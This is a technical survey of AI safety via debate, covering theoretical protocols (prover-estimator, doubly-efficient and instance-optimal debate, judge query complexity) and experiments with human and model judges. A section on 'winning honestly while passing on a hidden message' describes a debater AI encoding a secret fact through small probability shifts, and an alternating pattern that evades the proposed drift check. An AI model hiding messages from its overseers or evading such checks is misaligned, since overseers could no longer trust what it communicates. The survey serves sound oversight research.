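Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) say in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, their summary of the first version, that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the basic claims. The method is to take majority votes, as John von Neumann did to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. But someone has to judge whether the evidence is independent, since three studies, for example, may all depend on the same faulty measurement.

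Beth Barnes, who led the earlier experiments with people, praised the technical work but said it shouldn't change anyone's mind much about how serious obfuscation is. She thought the hard part had always been accepting honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones, not rejecting the obfuscated ones. She said the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her original post, and that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Irving agreed that the result doesn't settle the practical question, and hoped for more experiments with people and for datasets that test for obfuscation.

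Barnes is right that the theorem leaves the hardest part open. It does make failure safer, since a false argument that nobody can check no longer wins by default. How much developers give up for this safety depends on how many true answers have stable arguments, which nobody has measured.

Systematic human error is a separate problem. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, imagined people who always rate pleasant claims as probable and unpleasant ones as improbable. Alice could word her sub-claims so that people's answers contradict one another. Bob would then lose points either for disagreeing with people or for being inconsistent. Irving agreed that this is a big issue, especially when AI systems are used in safety research, because people like to believe that new safety methods will work.

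### Winning honestly while passing on a hidden message

Even when the correct side wins, it may use the debate to pursue another goal. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice correctly argues that it is, but she picks evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage, a claim nobody asked her to establish.

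They analyse this in the doubly-efficient protocol for random computations. Alice knows a hidden yes-or-no fact. She estimates each probability honestly, then adds a small amount Δ if the fact is true or subtracts Δ if it is false. If Δ is below 1/(16d), her chance of beating an honest Bob stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the computation answers "yes". When K is 2, as it is for the three studies, she can shift each probability by up to 0.02 points.

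A single shift of this size reveals almost nothing, but the evidence adds up over many steps, just as many flips reveal that a coin is slightly unfair. The information about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until it reaches a fixed share of the total uncertainty. For Δ near 0.02 points, reaching that share takes something like 23 million steps. If Bob disputes a step, the judge also sees Alice's stated probability, and its exact digits can reveal the fact at once.

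The result for T assumes that every step is uncertain, with probabilities between 1% and 99%, and that the hidden fact isn't already nearly known. It also counts everything the judge could read. But when Bob disputes nothing, the doubly-efficient judge needs to read only the final answer, so the message gets through only if someone reads the rest. Holland and colleagues measure how much information is available. They didn't test whether a real model would send such a message or whether it would influence a real judge.

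Their repair lets Bob make a second kind of challenge, which is to claim that Alice's probabilities have been off in the same direction over the last W steps. The judge then collects ratings for all W steps and compares the total error with a threshold. Alice wins with probability at most 1/150 if she shifts every probability by at least 1/(d√W), but she still wins a true case with probability at least 3/5 if she makes no shifts.

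This protection takes a lot of the judge's time. Catching a shift of 1/(16d) requires W = 256, and with K = 2 the judge would then need about 45 billion ratings instead of 80 million. A smaller shift could still reveal the fact in a longer debate. If the window covered the whole debate, the judge would ask more questions than M does, and the debate would save no human time.

Alice could also signal that the fact is true by adding Δ on odd steps and subtracting it on even ones, and signal that it is false by doing the reverse. Her errors would cancel over the window, but anyone who knew the pattern could still read the message. Holland and colleagues claim only to limit the strategy they studied, and suggest shorter interactions and restricted access to transcripts as other possible defences.

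### The protocols compared

In the table, S is the size of M's memory. The other symbols are as above.

| Protocol | Turns | Honest debater's work | Judge's queries to people | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate, 2018 | Polynomially many | Can be exponential | At most polynomially many | Debaters have unlimited computing power |
| Doubly-efficient, with halving | About 2 log₂ T + 1 | O(T log T) | O(1) | People answer consistently; the judge can read S bits at each halving |
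| Doubly-efficient, with cross-examination | 2 | O(T log T) | O(1) | People answer consistently; Alice can write out every step |
| Doubly-efficient, random answers | Up to 2T | O(K²T log T) | O(K²) | M is K-Lipschitz; the debaters can question copies of each other |
| The same, with the check for drift | Up to 2T | O(K²T log T) | O(K²W log W) | The same, and Alice's shifts all go in one direction |
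| Prover-estimator | 2d + 3 | Bob: O(m · 8ᵐ · n · d²/η²) | 1 per debate, over about ρᵈ debates | Alice has a ρ-stable argument and can answer its sub-claims; Bob knows what Alice knows |
| Single prover, most economical version | O(1) exchanges with the judge | Polynomial | O(1/ε) | The outcome survives a fraction ε of wrong answers; the prover has limited computing power |

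## How little of a debate the judge has to read

In doubly-efficient debate with cross-examination, a person answers only one question, however long Alice's record of the computation is. That count doesn't include what the judge reads to find out which question to ask. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this reading in bits.

Debate query complexity is the smallest number of bits a judge has to read, from the input and the transcript together, to be sure of the right verdict when the honest debater plays perfectly. Each bit the judge reads counts as one query. The debaters can see the whole input. The judge can look at any part of it and, after each bit, decide where to look next.

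The measure puts no limit on the length of the transcript or the number of turns.

### Following one path through a circuit

A circuit is a network of gates, each of which turns two bits into one. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is. Computer scientists call the number of levels of gates in a circuit its depth, but this section uses "levels" to avoid confusion with the depth of a debate.

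Suppose an applicant qualifies for a grant if she has sent a passport or a driving licence, and also a payslip or a bank statement. The input is four bits, one for each document. The rule is a circuit with two levels, with an OR gate for each requirement and an AND gate that combines them. Alice argues that the applicant doesn't qualify, and Bob argues that she does.

1. Alice has to name a requirement that the applicant fails. She names proof of income.
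2. Bob has to name a document that meets this requirement. He names the payslip.
3. The judge looks in the file for a payslip.

If Alice is right, both income documents are missing and Bob has to name one that isn't there. If she is wrong, Bob can name a document in the file whichever requirement she picks. The judge reads one bit from Alice, one from Bob and one from the input.

In general, this method requires one query for each level of the circuit plus one for the input. Brown-Cohen and colleagues adapted it from a game that Karchmer and Wigderson used to study circuits. If about a million inputs feed into a circuit with 20 levels, the debate takes 20 turns and the judge reads 21 bits. Because the judge reads the whole transcript, each extra turn adds one bit to read.

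Some circuits have few gates but many levels. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of lamps are lit in a row of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) lamps. A simple circuit works along the row and records after each lamp whether the count so far is odd or even. Each result depends on the one before, so the circuit has about as many levels as there are lamps. Following a path back through it could take more than a million turns, and the judge would have to read all of them.

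### Pointing to one gate

With cross-examination, Alice writes down all the results, "odd" or "even" after each lamp, and Bob names a lamp where she made a mistake. The judge reads:

- **20 bits from Bob,** which are enough to pick out one lamp among 2²⁰;
- **3 bits to check the step,** namely Alice's result before that lamp, the lamp itself and her result after it.

If the lamp is on and Alice wrote "odd" both times, she loses. Bob has no mistakes to find if Alice is honest, but if she is dishonest, she must have made at least one, because correct steps along the whole row would have led to the right answer.

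The same method works for any circuit. Bob names a gate, which takes log₂(size) bits, where size is the number of gates. The judge then reads the value Alice gave for that gate and the values of its two inputs, for a total of log₂(size) + 3 bits. The judge already knows the circuit's layout and doesn't have to read the gate's type.

The table compares the two methods for circuits with about a million gates.

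| Levels in the circuit | Method | Turns | Length of transcript | Bits the judge reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Follow a path | 20 | 20 bits | 21 |
| 20 | Point to a gate | 2 | About a million bits | 23 |
| 1,000 | Follow a path | 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 1,001 |
| 1,000 | Point to a gate | 2 | About a million bits | 23 |

Here the judge can have far less to read in the debate with two turns than in the debate with 1,000. Alice makes all her claims before Bob speaks, so he can go straight to the error instead of approaching it one level at a time. But the transcript is much longer, so Alice has more to write and Bob has more to check.

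The table combines consecutive statements by one debater into a single turn. In the paper's formal model, however, each statement is a single bit and the debaters strictly alternate, so Alice's record takes about a million rounds. The judge ignores whatever Bob writes during those rounds.

### The least a judge can read

For the lamps, the judge can't do much better than 23 bits. There is one place to look first, two possible places to look second (depending on the first bit), four to look third, and so on. So a judge who reads k bits has at most 2ᵏ − 1 possible places to look. With 20 bits that is 1,048,575, one fewer than the number of lamps.

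If the judge would never look at a particular lamp, whatever the debaters wrote, switching it would change the right answer without changing which debater could win. The judge must therefore read at least 21 bits. By the same reasoning, the judge needs more than log n queries for any question whose answer can depend on all n of its input bits.

Counting the places where the judge might look also gives a limit on how long a debate needs to be. If the judge reads k bits, 2ᵏ rounds are enough, where a round is one bit from each debater (2ᵏ⁺¹ turns). The debaters can leave out any round that the judge would never look at. Later statements may have been replies to that round, but the honest debater can imagine one possible statement by the opponent and continue as if the opponent had made it.

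Letting the judge choose at random where to look doesn't help much either. Suppose two rows of lamps differ only at lamp 700, so Alice is right about one row and Bob is right about the other. Each debater argues as they honestly would about the row where they are right. The same transcript could then come from a debate about either row, so the judge can tell which row it is only by looking at lamp 700.

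A judge who reads fewer than log n − 3 bits can look at fewer than an eighth of the lamps. If every lamp is equally likely to be the one that matters, the judge misses it at least seven times in eight and is then wrong half the time, so the error rate is at least 7/16, or about 44%. For the row of 2²⁰ lamps, even a judge who may be wrong a third of the time must read at least 17 bits.

An older result seems to contradict this, but it doesn't count the input that the judge reads. According to Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor proved that a randomised judge can settle any PSPACE question by reading the entire input and a constant number of bits of the debate.

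In Drucker's own version, the debaters write their statements in an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy. If Alice's answer is wrong, an honest Bob can ensure that the transcript differs in a fixed share of its bits from every transcript that should win. Alice then adds a final proof, and a few random checks have a reasonable chance of exposing her. The lamps have no such redundancy, because a single lamp can decide the answer and naming that lamp takes 20 bits.

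### From single circuits to PSPACE

The main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues is that the questions a judge can settle by reading O(log n) bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. The "/poly" means that the judge is given advice of polynomial length, which can depend on the question's length but not its content.

The proof that O(log n) bits are enough for these questions starts with the 2018 debate, in which the judge runs a polynomial-time algorithm on the whole transcript. In the new version, Alice runs that algorithm for the judge after the debate ends and writes out every gate of the computation. Bob then points to one gate, and the judge checks it. If the question is 1,000 bits long and the original judge needed n³ gates (a billion), the new judge reads 33 bits.

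Repeating the trick doesn't reduce the reading further. A judge who reads 33 bits could look in any of billions of places, depending on what they find, so a circuit for this judge may also have billions of gates. Checking one of those gates would again take about 33 bits, plus another three.

To prove the converse, suppose a judge reads 2 log n bits, or about 20 for a question of 1,000 bits. Across all possible sequences of those bits, the judge can look at only about a million places, so a table of about a million rows can list where to look next after each sequence and what verdict to give at the end. This table serves as the advice. The limit on rounds keeps the debate to about a million of them. The table's length and the number of rounds both grow as n², which is polynomial, so an ordinary judge with the table can run the debate, and the question is in PSPACE/poly.

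Brown-Cohen and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that a million-bit input requires only around 20 queries, however complex the problem is. O(log n) can hide a constant factor. If the original judge's computation has n³ gates, their method takes 63 queries for an input of that size, so the judge still has to read only 63 bits.

### Why it is hard to prove that a judge must read more

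Nobody has proved that any particular problem in NP requires the judge to read much more than the minimum. Suppose the judge had to read at least log n + 6 bits for some problem in NP, or about 26 bits for an input of a million bits. The judge needs to read only log(size) + 3 bits when the debaters point to a gate in a circuit that solves the problem, where size is the number of gates. Every circuit for this problem would therefore need at least 8n gates.

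That would be a breakthrough in the study of circuits. The best lower bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite for a specific problem is about 5n gates, for circuits built from AND and OR. If circuits can use any two-input gate, the record for problems in P is about 3.1n, according to *Polynomial formulations as a barrier for reduction-based hardness proofs* (2022). For 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in NP, *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026) gives a lower bound of about 2.4n.

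Researchers would like to prove far larger bounds. As *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) explains, a problem that needs more than polynomially many gates can't be in P. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, either judges need to read very little of a debate for every problem that computers can solve efficiently, or someone could use debates to prove new results about circuits.

### What the count of bits leaves out

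Like the 2018 theorem, these results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge could still read so little if the debaters were limited.

Everyone must also know the circuit that the judge would use. Alice can write out each gate of a known algorithm, but she can't do this for a person's judgement. If the judge is a large language model, the debaters may not be able to use its structure either.

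The judge must also read every bit correctly. If, for illustration, a judge misreads each bit 1% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake in 23 bits is about 21%. A mistake in Bob's 20 bits sends the judge to a different gate, where Alice may have done nothing wrong, so she could win even though Bob had found her error.

Some bits are much harder to obtain than others. A judge can see in a moment whether a lamp is on, but could need days to decide whether a medical study is flawed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how questions about human values would change the number of bits the judge must read, and whether debates between real language models would need as little reading as the theory predicts.

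### A judge who asks more when the argument is fragile

Li and colleagues count questions to human judgement instead of bits. In their example, an AI research agent, Alice, says a statistical assumption is justified because most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and she says 66 qualify. Bob doesn't know which of those 66 claims are false, if any, so he picks one at random.

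If Alice is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers qualify, and at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob therefore has at least a 26% chance of picking a false one. If she had claimed only 50 papers, a single false claim could overturn the majority, and his chance could be as low as 2%.

The protocol forbids Alice from relying on an argument that fragile:

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She breaks her answer into sub-claims and says whether each is true. She loses if they don't imply her answer.
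3. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the sub-claims. If the sensitivity is above a fixed limit, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, and the debaters repeat steps 2 and 3 for it.
5. After d levels, a person judges the last sub-claim. Alice wins if the person agrees with her.

Each debate takes 2d + 1 turns and one human judgement. The sensitivity is the same number ρ that measures stability in prover-estimator debate. Li and colleagues show that it equals fractional block sensitivity, which also determines how often Bob should pick each sub-claim. If he follows these probabilities, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false sub-claim at each level, and so at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of catching a lie over the whole debate.

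An honest Alice with a stable argument wins every time, so developers can run the debate repeatedly and reject her answer if she loses any of them. The table gives the number of debates needed for a 95% chance of catching a lie, assuming three levels with 99 sub-claims at each and the same margin throughout. Each debate takes one human judgement.

| Sub-claims Alice says are true | Fewest that must be false if she is wrong | ρ | Debates needed |
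|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 22 |
| 75 | 26 | 2.9 | 71 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 174 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | About 374,000 |

Checking every sub-claim at the lowest level would take 970,299 judgements.

Some sub-claims matter more than others. Suppose a conclusion holds only if one large trial is sound and a majority of 99 small studies support it, and Alice says that the trial is sound and all 99 studies support the conclusion. Bob should pick the large trial about a third of the time and one of the small studies otherwise. This argument has a ρ of about 3. It doesn't meet the requirements of the single-prover protocols of Chen and colleagues, in which a conclusion must survive errors in any small fraction of the answers, because an error about the large trial alone would make it fail.

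### What the new protocol improves

The protocol works for the same class of questions as the one in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, but Bob's task is much simpler because he only has to understand how Alice's conclusion depends on her sub-claims. He doesn't have to estimate probabilities or know as much as she does.

The guarantee is also stronger. Playing honestly is now the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, and this holds for each question, not just on average. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, but they haven't tested it.

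As in prover-estimator debate, a true argument can lose if it is fragile. With a limit of 4 on ρ, an honest Alice with a correct ten-step proof loses immediately. Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural, because people should distrust an argument that relies on many uncertain judgements and fails if any one of them is wrong. This reason applies better to the argument from 50 papers than to the proof.

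The results also assume that the final human judgement is always right. If people made a random mistake in 1% of cases, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 174 debates about 83% of the time. Developers would have to compare how often she lost with how often they expected people to be wrong, which would take more debates.

### Why no protocol can ask much less

Li and colleagues call their protocol "instance optimal", meaning that it uses close to the minimum number of human judgements for each question, not just for the hardest ones. If the best available argument for an answer has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, any protocol that checks it reliably needs on the order of ρᵈ human judgements. With ρ equal to 4 and three levels, a protocol that is right at least 90% of the time needs at least 52.

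The reason is that false sub-claims can always be where the judge is least likely to look. However the judge distributes questions among the sub-claims, some set that could overturn the conclusion gets at most 1/ρ of the questions. The same is true at every level below, so the share falls to 1/ρᵈ at the bottom. A judge who asks far fewer than ρᵈ questions will probably miss the false claims, even after seeing Alice's whole argument and with help from an honest Bob. The proof assumes that all the questions at the lowest level are different. If they were all the same, one answer would settle them all.

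Developers benefit on easy questions only if they set the limit on ρ to suit those questions. If the limit is too low, Alice may have no argument she is allowed to use, and if it is too high, developers have to run more debates in case she uses a fragile one.

The minimum of ρᵈ applies to the total number of questions Bob and the judge ask, so it doesn't set a minimum for human time alone. In doubly-efficient debate, Bob can predict people's answers and leave one question for a person. But Alice then has to write out the entire tree of sub-claims, and Bob has to check it. If each claim split into 99 sub-claims, the lowest of ten levels would contain about 90 billion billion sub-claims.

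The lower bound also treats human judgement as a black box, available to a protocol only through answers to questions. Chen and colleagues add structure by replacing human judgement with a source of answers that follows a low-degree polynomial, a formula so constrained that a false version disagrees with the true one almost everywhere. A single random check is then enough to expose a prover with limited computing power. Programmers can convert a database into this form, but nobody knows of such a formula for human judgement.

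## Short debates about evidence the judge cannot see

In most theoretical protocols, the judge can check the last disputed claim directly. In many experiments, though, only the debaters can see the picture or text they are arguing about, and the judge has to rely on what they choose to reveal. Each debater reveals whatever helps their own side, so the judge must allow for what they may have left out.

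### Two arguments about five facts

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) analyse this situation in *Debates and Decisions*, using a model small enough to solve exactly. In one example, Alice and Bob debate which of two television channels is better. Alice argues for channel A and Bob for channel B. An expert has written a report for each of the five weekdays, naming the better channel that day. Both debaters have read all five reports, but the listener, who wants to choose the channel that was better on more days, has read none.

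The debaters can't misquote a report, and each may cite only reports that favour their own channel. If there were time for three reports, the listener could always choose correctly by asking Alice for three and believing her only if she had them. Glazer and Rubinstein allow time for only two. They count how many of the 32 possible sets of results lead the listener to the wrong channel. A listener who chose channel A without hearing anything would be wrong in 16 of them.

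Suppose only Alice speaks. If the listener believes her whenever she cites two reports, she wins wrongly in all ten cases where channel A won on exactly two days. The listener makes fewer mistakes by requiring her to cite either two days from Monday to Wednesday or both Thursday and Friday. Alice always has such a pair when channel A won on three or more days. The listener is now wrong only in the four cases where channel A won on exactly two days and those days form an acceptable pair.

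Letting Bob speak at the same time leads to more mistakes. Each debater cites one report without knowing what the other will cite. Under the best rule for this format, the outcome is a coin toss in ten of the 32 cases, so the judge makes five mistakes on average.

If Bob hears Alice's report before he answers, the listener can get down to three mistakes with this rule:

| Alice cites | Bob wins only if he cites |
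|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

Suppose Alice cites Monday and Bob answers with Wednesday. He would have cited Tuesday if he could, so the listener learns that Tuesday's report favours channel A, and now knows the results for three days from two arguments. The rule still fails when channel A won only on Monday and Tuesday, only on Wednesday and Thursday, or only on Monday, Wednesday and Friday.

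All three formats have two arguments, so the difference in results comes entirely from who speaks and when. Adding an opponent who can't respond makes the judge less accurate here, while adding one who can respond prevents one mistake in 32.

Under the best rule, Alice wins if she cites Monday and Bob answers with Wednesday. She also wins if she cites Wednesday and he answers with Monday, even though every day counts equally. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal procedure in their model is sequential and has some inconsistency of this kind.

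People seem to reason in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students whether Wednesday's or Thursday's report would be the better answer to Tuesday's, and about 69% chose Wednesday's. They also asked 62 students how best to answer an opponent who argues that education has got worse in Amsterdam, and 78% chose the reply that it had improved in Brussels over the same claim about Manila, Cairo or Mexico City. These surveys show which replies students find persuasive, but not whether judges with these instincts make fewer mistakes.

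Kovařík and Carey's judge, who also sees one fact at a time, treats the facts as if nobody had selected them. Glazer and Rubinstein's listener does better by drawing conclusions from what a debater failed to cite. But this works only if the listener fixes the rule for drawing these conclusions in advance, and the debaters know the rule and play perfectly. Someone reading an ordinary transcript can't be sure whether Bob left out Tuesday because it counted against him or because he didn't think of it.

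### Why a commitment was worth more than two pixels

Irving and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2018 with images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw each image and took turns revealing one pixel at a time. The judge, a small neural network, saw only those pixels. One debater had to argue for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, but neither could lie about a pixel.

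Irving and colleagues first trained the judge on pixels chosen at random. It recognised 48.2% of digits from four random pixels and 59.4% from six. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest debater won 85.2% of the time with four and 88.9% with six.

The debaters were search programs that simulated 10,000 continuations before each move and could consult the judge while simulating. The experiment therefore paired nearly perfect players with a judge that made mistakes.

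In these debates, the liar had to name a false digit before either debater revealed a pixel. Irving and colleagues also tried a version without this requirement, in which the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit.

| Pixels revealed | Judge with random pixels | Debate without commitment | Debate with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

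With four pixels, commitment added 25.5 percentage points. Two more pixels added 14.7 points without commitment and only 3.7 with it. The honest debater did better with four pixels and a commitment than with six pixels and no commitment.

If the image shows a 5 and the liar hasn't committed to a digit, the honest debater has to choose pixels that make 5 look more likely than all nine other digits at once. If the liar has committed to 8, the honest debater only needs pixels that distinguish a 5 from an 8. The liar could still choose any lie, because the program played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if he won any of those games.

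Commitment also made the order of play less important. With four pixels and no commitment, the honest debater won 51.0% of games when moving first and 68.4% when moving second. With commitment, the figures were 83.8% and 86.7%.

In most of the successful lies, the debater claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that their rules caused this, because debaters could reveal only pixels that belonged to the digit. To prove that a 5 isn't an 8, an honest debater would want to reveal the empty space where an 8 has another stroke, but the rules forbid that and more turns don't make up for it.

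The 3.7-point difference is a poor measure of how much two more turns of argument help, because each turn also gave the judge another pixel. Without any debate, a judge given six random pixels scored 11 points higher than one given four. The six-pixel judge was also a different network from the four-pixel judge.

### Stories the judge has not read

Later experiments replaced the image with a long passage of text, usually from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice reading comprehension questions. The experimenters usually reduced each question to one right and one wrong answer and hid the passage from the judge.

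Parrish and colleagues published two studies in 2022, *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* and *Two-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions*. In both, people who had read a passage wrote arguments for judges who had not read it in full. A debate needs a statement from each side, so "turn" in these titles means a round, and judges had two statements in the first study and four in the second. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither kind of debate improved the judges' accuracy.

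In 2023, Michael and colleagues ran debates between people that also used a text hidden from the judge. Judges reached 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with consultancy. Part of the contrast with the 2022 results may come from the fact that they compared debate with consultancy rather than with a judge who answers alone.

The AI company Anthropic described its experiments in a "Fall 2023" update. In earlier attempts, its models had failed to engage with their opponents and had lost track of the argument over several rounds, so the new debates had one round and no replies. In this format, which is close to double consultancy, one model wrote an argument for each answer without seeing the other argument, and tried to anticipate the most obvious objections.

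The debaters could quote as much of the passage as they liked. A program compared each quotation with the passage and marked those that matched. The judge had instructions to trust only marked quotations.

Anthropic then trained both models. The debater received a higher reward the further it moved the judge towards its assigned answer, and the judge learned from the correct answers to 1,586 questions. On 500 other questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% before training to 77.7% after 50 training steps. A "blind" judge, which saw only the question and the two answers, learned from the same questions and stayed at about 67%. The trained judge therefore became better at using the arguments, and didn't just learn what right answers tend to look like.

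Anthropic also hoped that the judge would become more accurate as the debaters became stronger, but found no clear effect. Accuracy did fall sharply when the dishonest side was much stronger than the honest side, though it fell less for the trained judge.

Khan and colleagues ran longer debates in 2024, in which two models argued for three rounds and the judge read six turns. The debaters wrote simultaneously within each round, but from the second round on, each could answer the other's earlier arguments. The stories were about 7,000 tokens (roughly 5,000 words), and the debaters had a similar tool for verified quotations.

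Khan and colleagues also trained 30 human judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. The judging took more than a thousand hours. The most persuasive debaters wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and another model picked the one most likely to convince a judge.

| Experiment | Judge | Turns | Judge alone | After debate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
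| Anthropic | Model, before training | 2, no replies | 67.2% | 73.1% | 5.9 |
| Anthropic | Model, after 50 steps | 2, no replies | 67.0% | 77.7% | 10.7 |
| Khan and colleagues | Model | 6 | 48% | 76% | 28 |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 6 | 60% | 88% | 28 |

The difference between 11 and 28 points can't be attributed to the four extra turns, because the two experiments also used different models and different kinds of questions. Khan and colleagues selected hard questions, on which a model that hadn't read the story did no better than guessing. Anthropic used a random sample, and its blind judge could already answer two thirds of the questions. Khan and colleagues' headline figures also can't be used to work out the gain from each round, because they all come from debates of the same length.

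### What the quotations contribute

As with revealed pixels in the digit experiment, a debater can choose verified quotations that mislead the judge but can't make them up. Some of the gain in these experiments may therefore come from the judge reading parts of the story rather than from the debaters answering each other.

Consultancy gives a rough way to separate the two, because Khan and colleagues' consultants could also quote from the story. With human judges, a single speaker with quotations produced 18 of the 28 points, even though half the speakers were arguing for the wrong answer. With the model judge, a single speaker produced only 6, and the other 22 came when there was an opponent. Apparently, people could learn a lot by questioning one unreliable speaker, while the model needed a second speaker to present the other side.

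This still doesn't isolate the effect of the arguments. An opponent adds quotations as well as objections, and a consultant defending a wrong answer picks misleading quotations. A cleaner test would give judges both sides' quotations without the arguments. Anthropic's debates show that evidence and argument from both sides can help before either side has replied to the other, but only by 6 to 11 points.

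Khan and colleagues' judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did, because persuasiveness helped consultants most when they were arguing for the wrong answer.

The people who wrote the arguments in 2022 had read the text, just as the debaters in the studies from 2023 on had, so knowledge of the text can't explain why the later studies found gains. Khan and colleagues screened their human judges and used the most persuasive of 16 drafts, and Anthropic trained its judge. These choices may have helped, but the studies differ in too many ways to show which one mattered. The 2022 studies suggest that a second round won't help a judge who got nothing useful from the first.

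### Debates with nothing to quote

Carro and colleagues removed the quotations but kept the difference in knowledge. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one is that it funded research into them and concluded that they weren't viable.

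Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three simultaneous rounds, for a total of six turns of up to 100 words each. In the debate about supersonic flight, one debater pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other maintained that nobody had built a reliable supersonic airliner, and that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist. A judge who has never heard of Concorde has to decide which debater is making things up.

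Carro and colleagues recruited people online and kept 507 responses across five experiments. Each person chose a statement and rated their confidence, then read a debate or took part in a consultancy, and then answered again. About half began with a correct general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft exist, and the rest with a false one.

Three groups answered a question, read a debate, and then answered the question again. Two of the groups also discussed it, one with other people and one with two AI models, but only after giving their second answers. The table converts the reported percentages into numbers of people.

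| Group | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 41 | 39 | 16 | 18 |
| Debate only | 92 | 38 | 53 | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, then discussion with people | 127 | 66 | 80 | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, then discussion with models | 105 | 53 | 57 | 18 | 14 |

The headline result comes from the group of 92, whose accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Of the three groups' gains, only this one was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. It probably overstates the benefit, because the group started unusually low. Someone guessing at random would also get at least 53 out of 92 right about 9% of the time. The other two groups read the same kind of debate and gained 11 and 4 points.

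The evidence for debate is stronger when the three groups are pooled. Among 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. Debates corrected 58 of them and misled 25, whereas consultancy misled slightly more people than it corrected.

Consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, while their accuracy fell slightly. In the group of 92, confidence rose from 58 to 68. High confidence after a debate was at least informative, since 75% of the judges who put theirs at 85 or more were right.

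People who started with a false general belief changed their minds most. Of the 45 such people in the group of 92, 9 chose the true statement before the debate and 20 did afterwards, still fewer than half. Another group read a debate and then answered a different question on the same general topic. They were right 58% of the time, close to the result for the original question but not significantly better than chance.

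These gains are much smaller than the 28 points that Khan and colleagues found for human judges, which fits the idea that verified quotations produce much of the gain. But those judges had also passed a selection test and spent far longer on the task, and each question could be answered from a single text.

Discussion among the judges did not improve their accuracy. After reading the debate, groups of two to four people discussed it for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose by 5 points. Majority voting without discussion was about as accurate, at 62.5%, when Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three.

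### Why the model judges gained less

Most of the AI judges knew the answers already. Carro and colleagues tested eight models, none of them told what to believe, before and after the debates:

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 63% |
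| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 59% |

Only GPT-5.2's rise and Gemma's fall were statistically significant. The five larger models had little to learn from a debater because they had probably read everything it could tell them in training. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which would explain why Khan and colleagues' model judges gained as much as people did.

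The three small models had room to improve but got worse, largely because they favoured whichever argument they read first. Llama was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 68% and 27%. The debaters wrote simultaneously so that neither could answer the other within a round, but a judge still has to read one argument first. Showing each debate in both orders reveals this bias but doesn't remove it.

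Carro and colleagues also tried to give the judge models false beliefs that the debates could correct. They told some judges to answer as if they held a true general belief and others as if they held a false one. With Claude Sonnet 4, debate raised the accuracy of judges given a true belief from 91% to 93%, but lowered the accuracy of judges given a false belief from 13% to 8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20% when given a false belief.

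These changes are hard to interpret because the instructions told the judges both to keep to the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the two may conflict. A judge who holds on to a false belief may be following the first instruction. The comparison between people and models therefore depends on their prior knowledge as well as their skill at judging debates and, in some experiments, on how each model interprets its instructions.

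### Whether the gain came early or late

Carro and colleagues asked people for their answers only before the first round and after the third. Those who changed their minds may have done so after two turns, or only once the debaters had answered each other. The gain of 10 points over six turns could also be what remained of a larger early gain that later rounds partly reversed.

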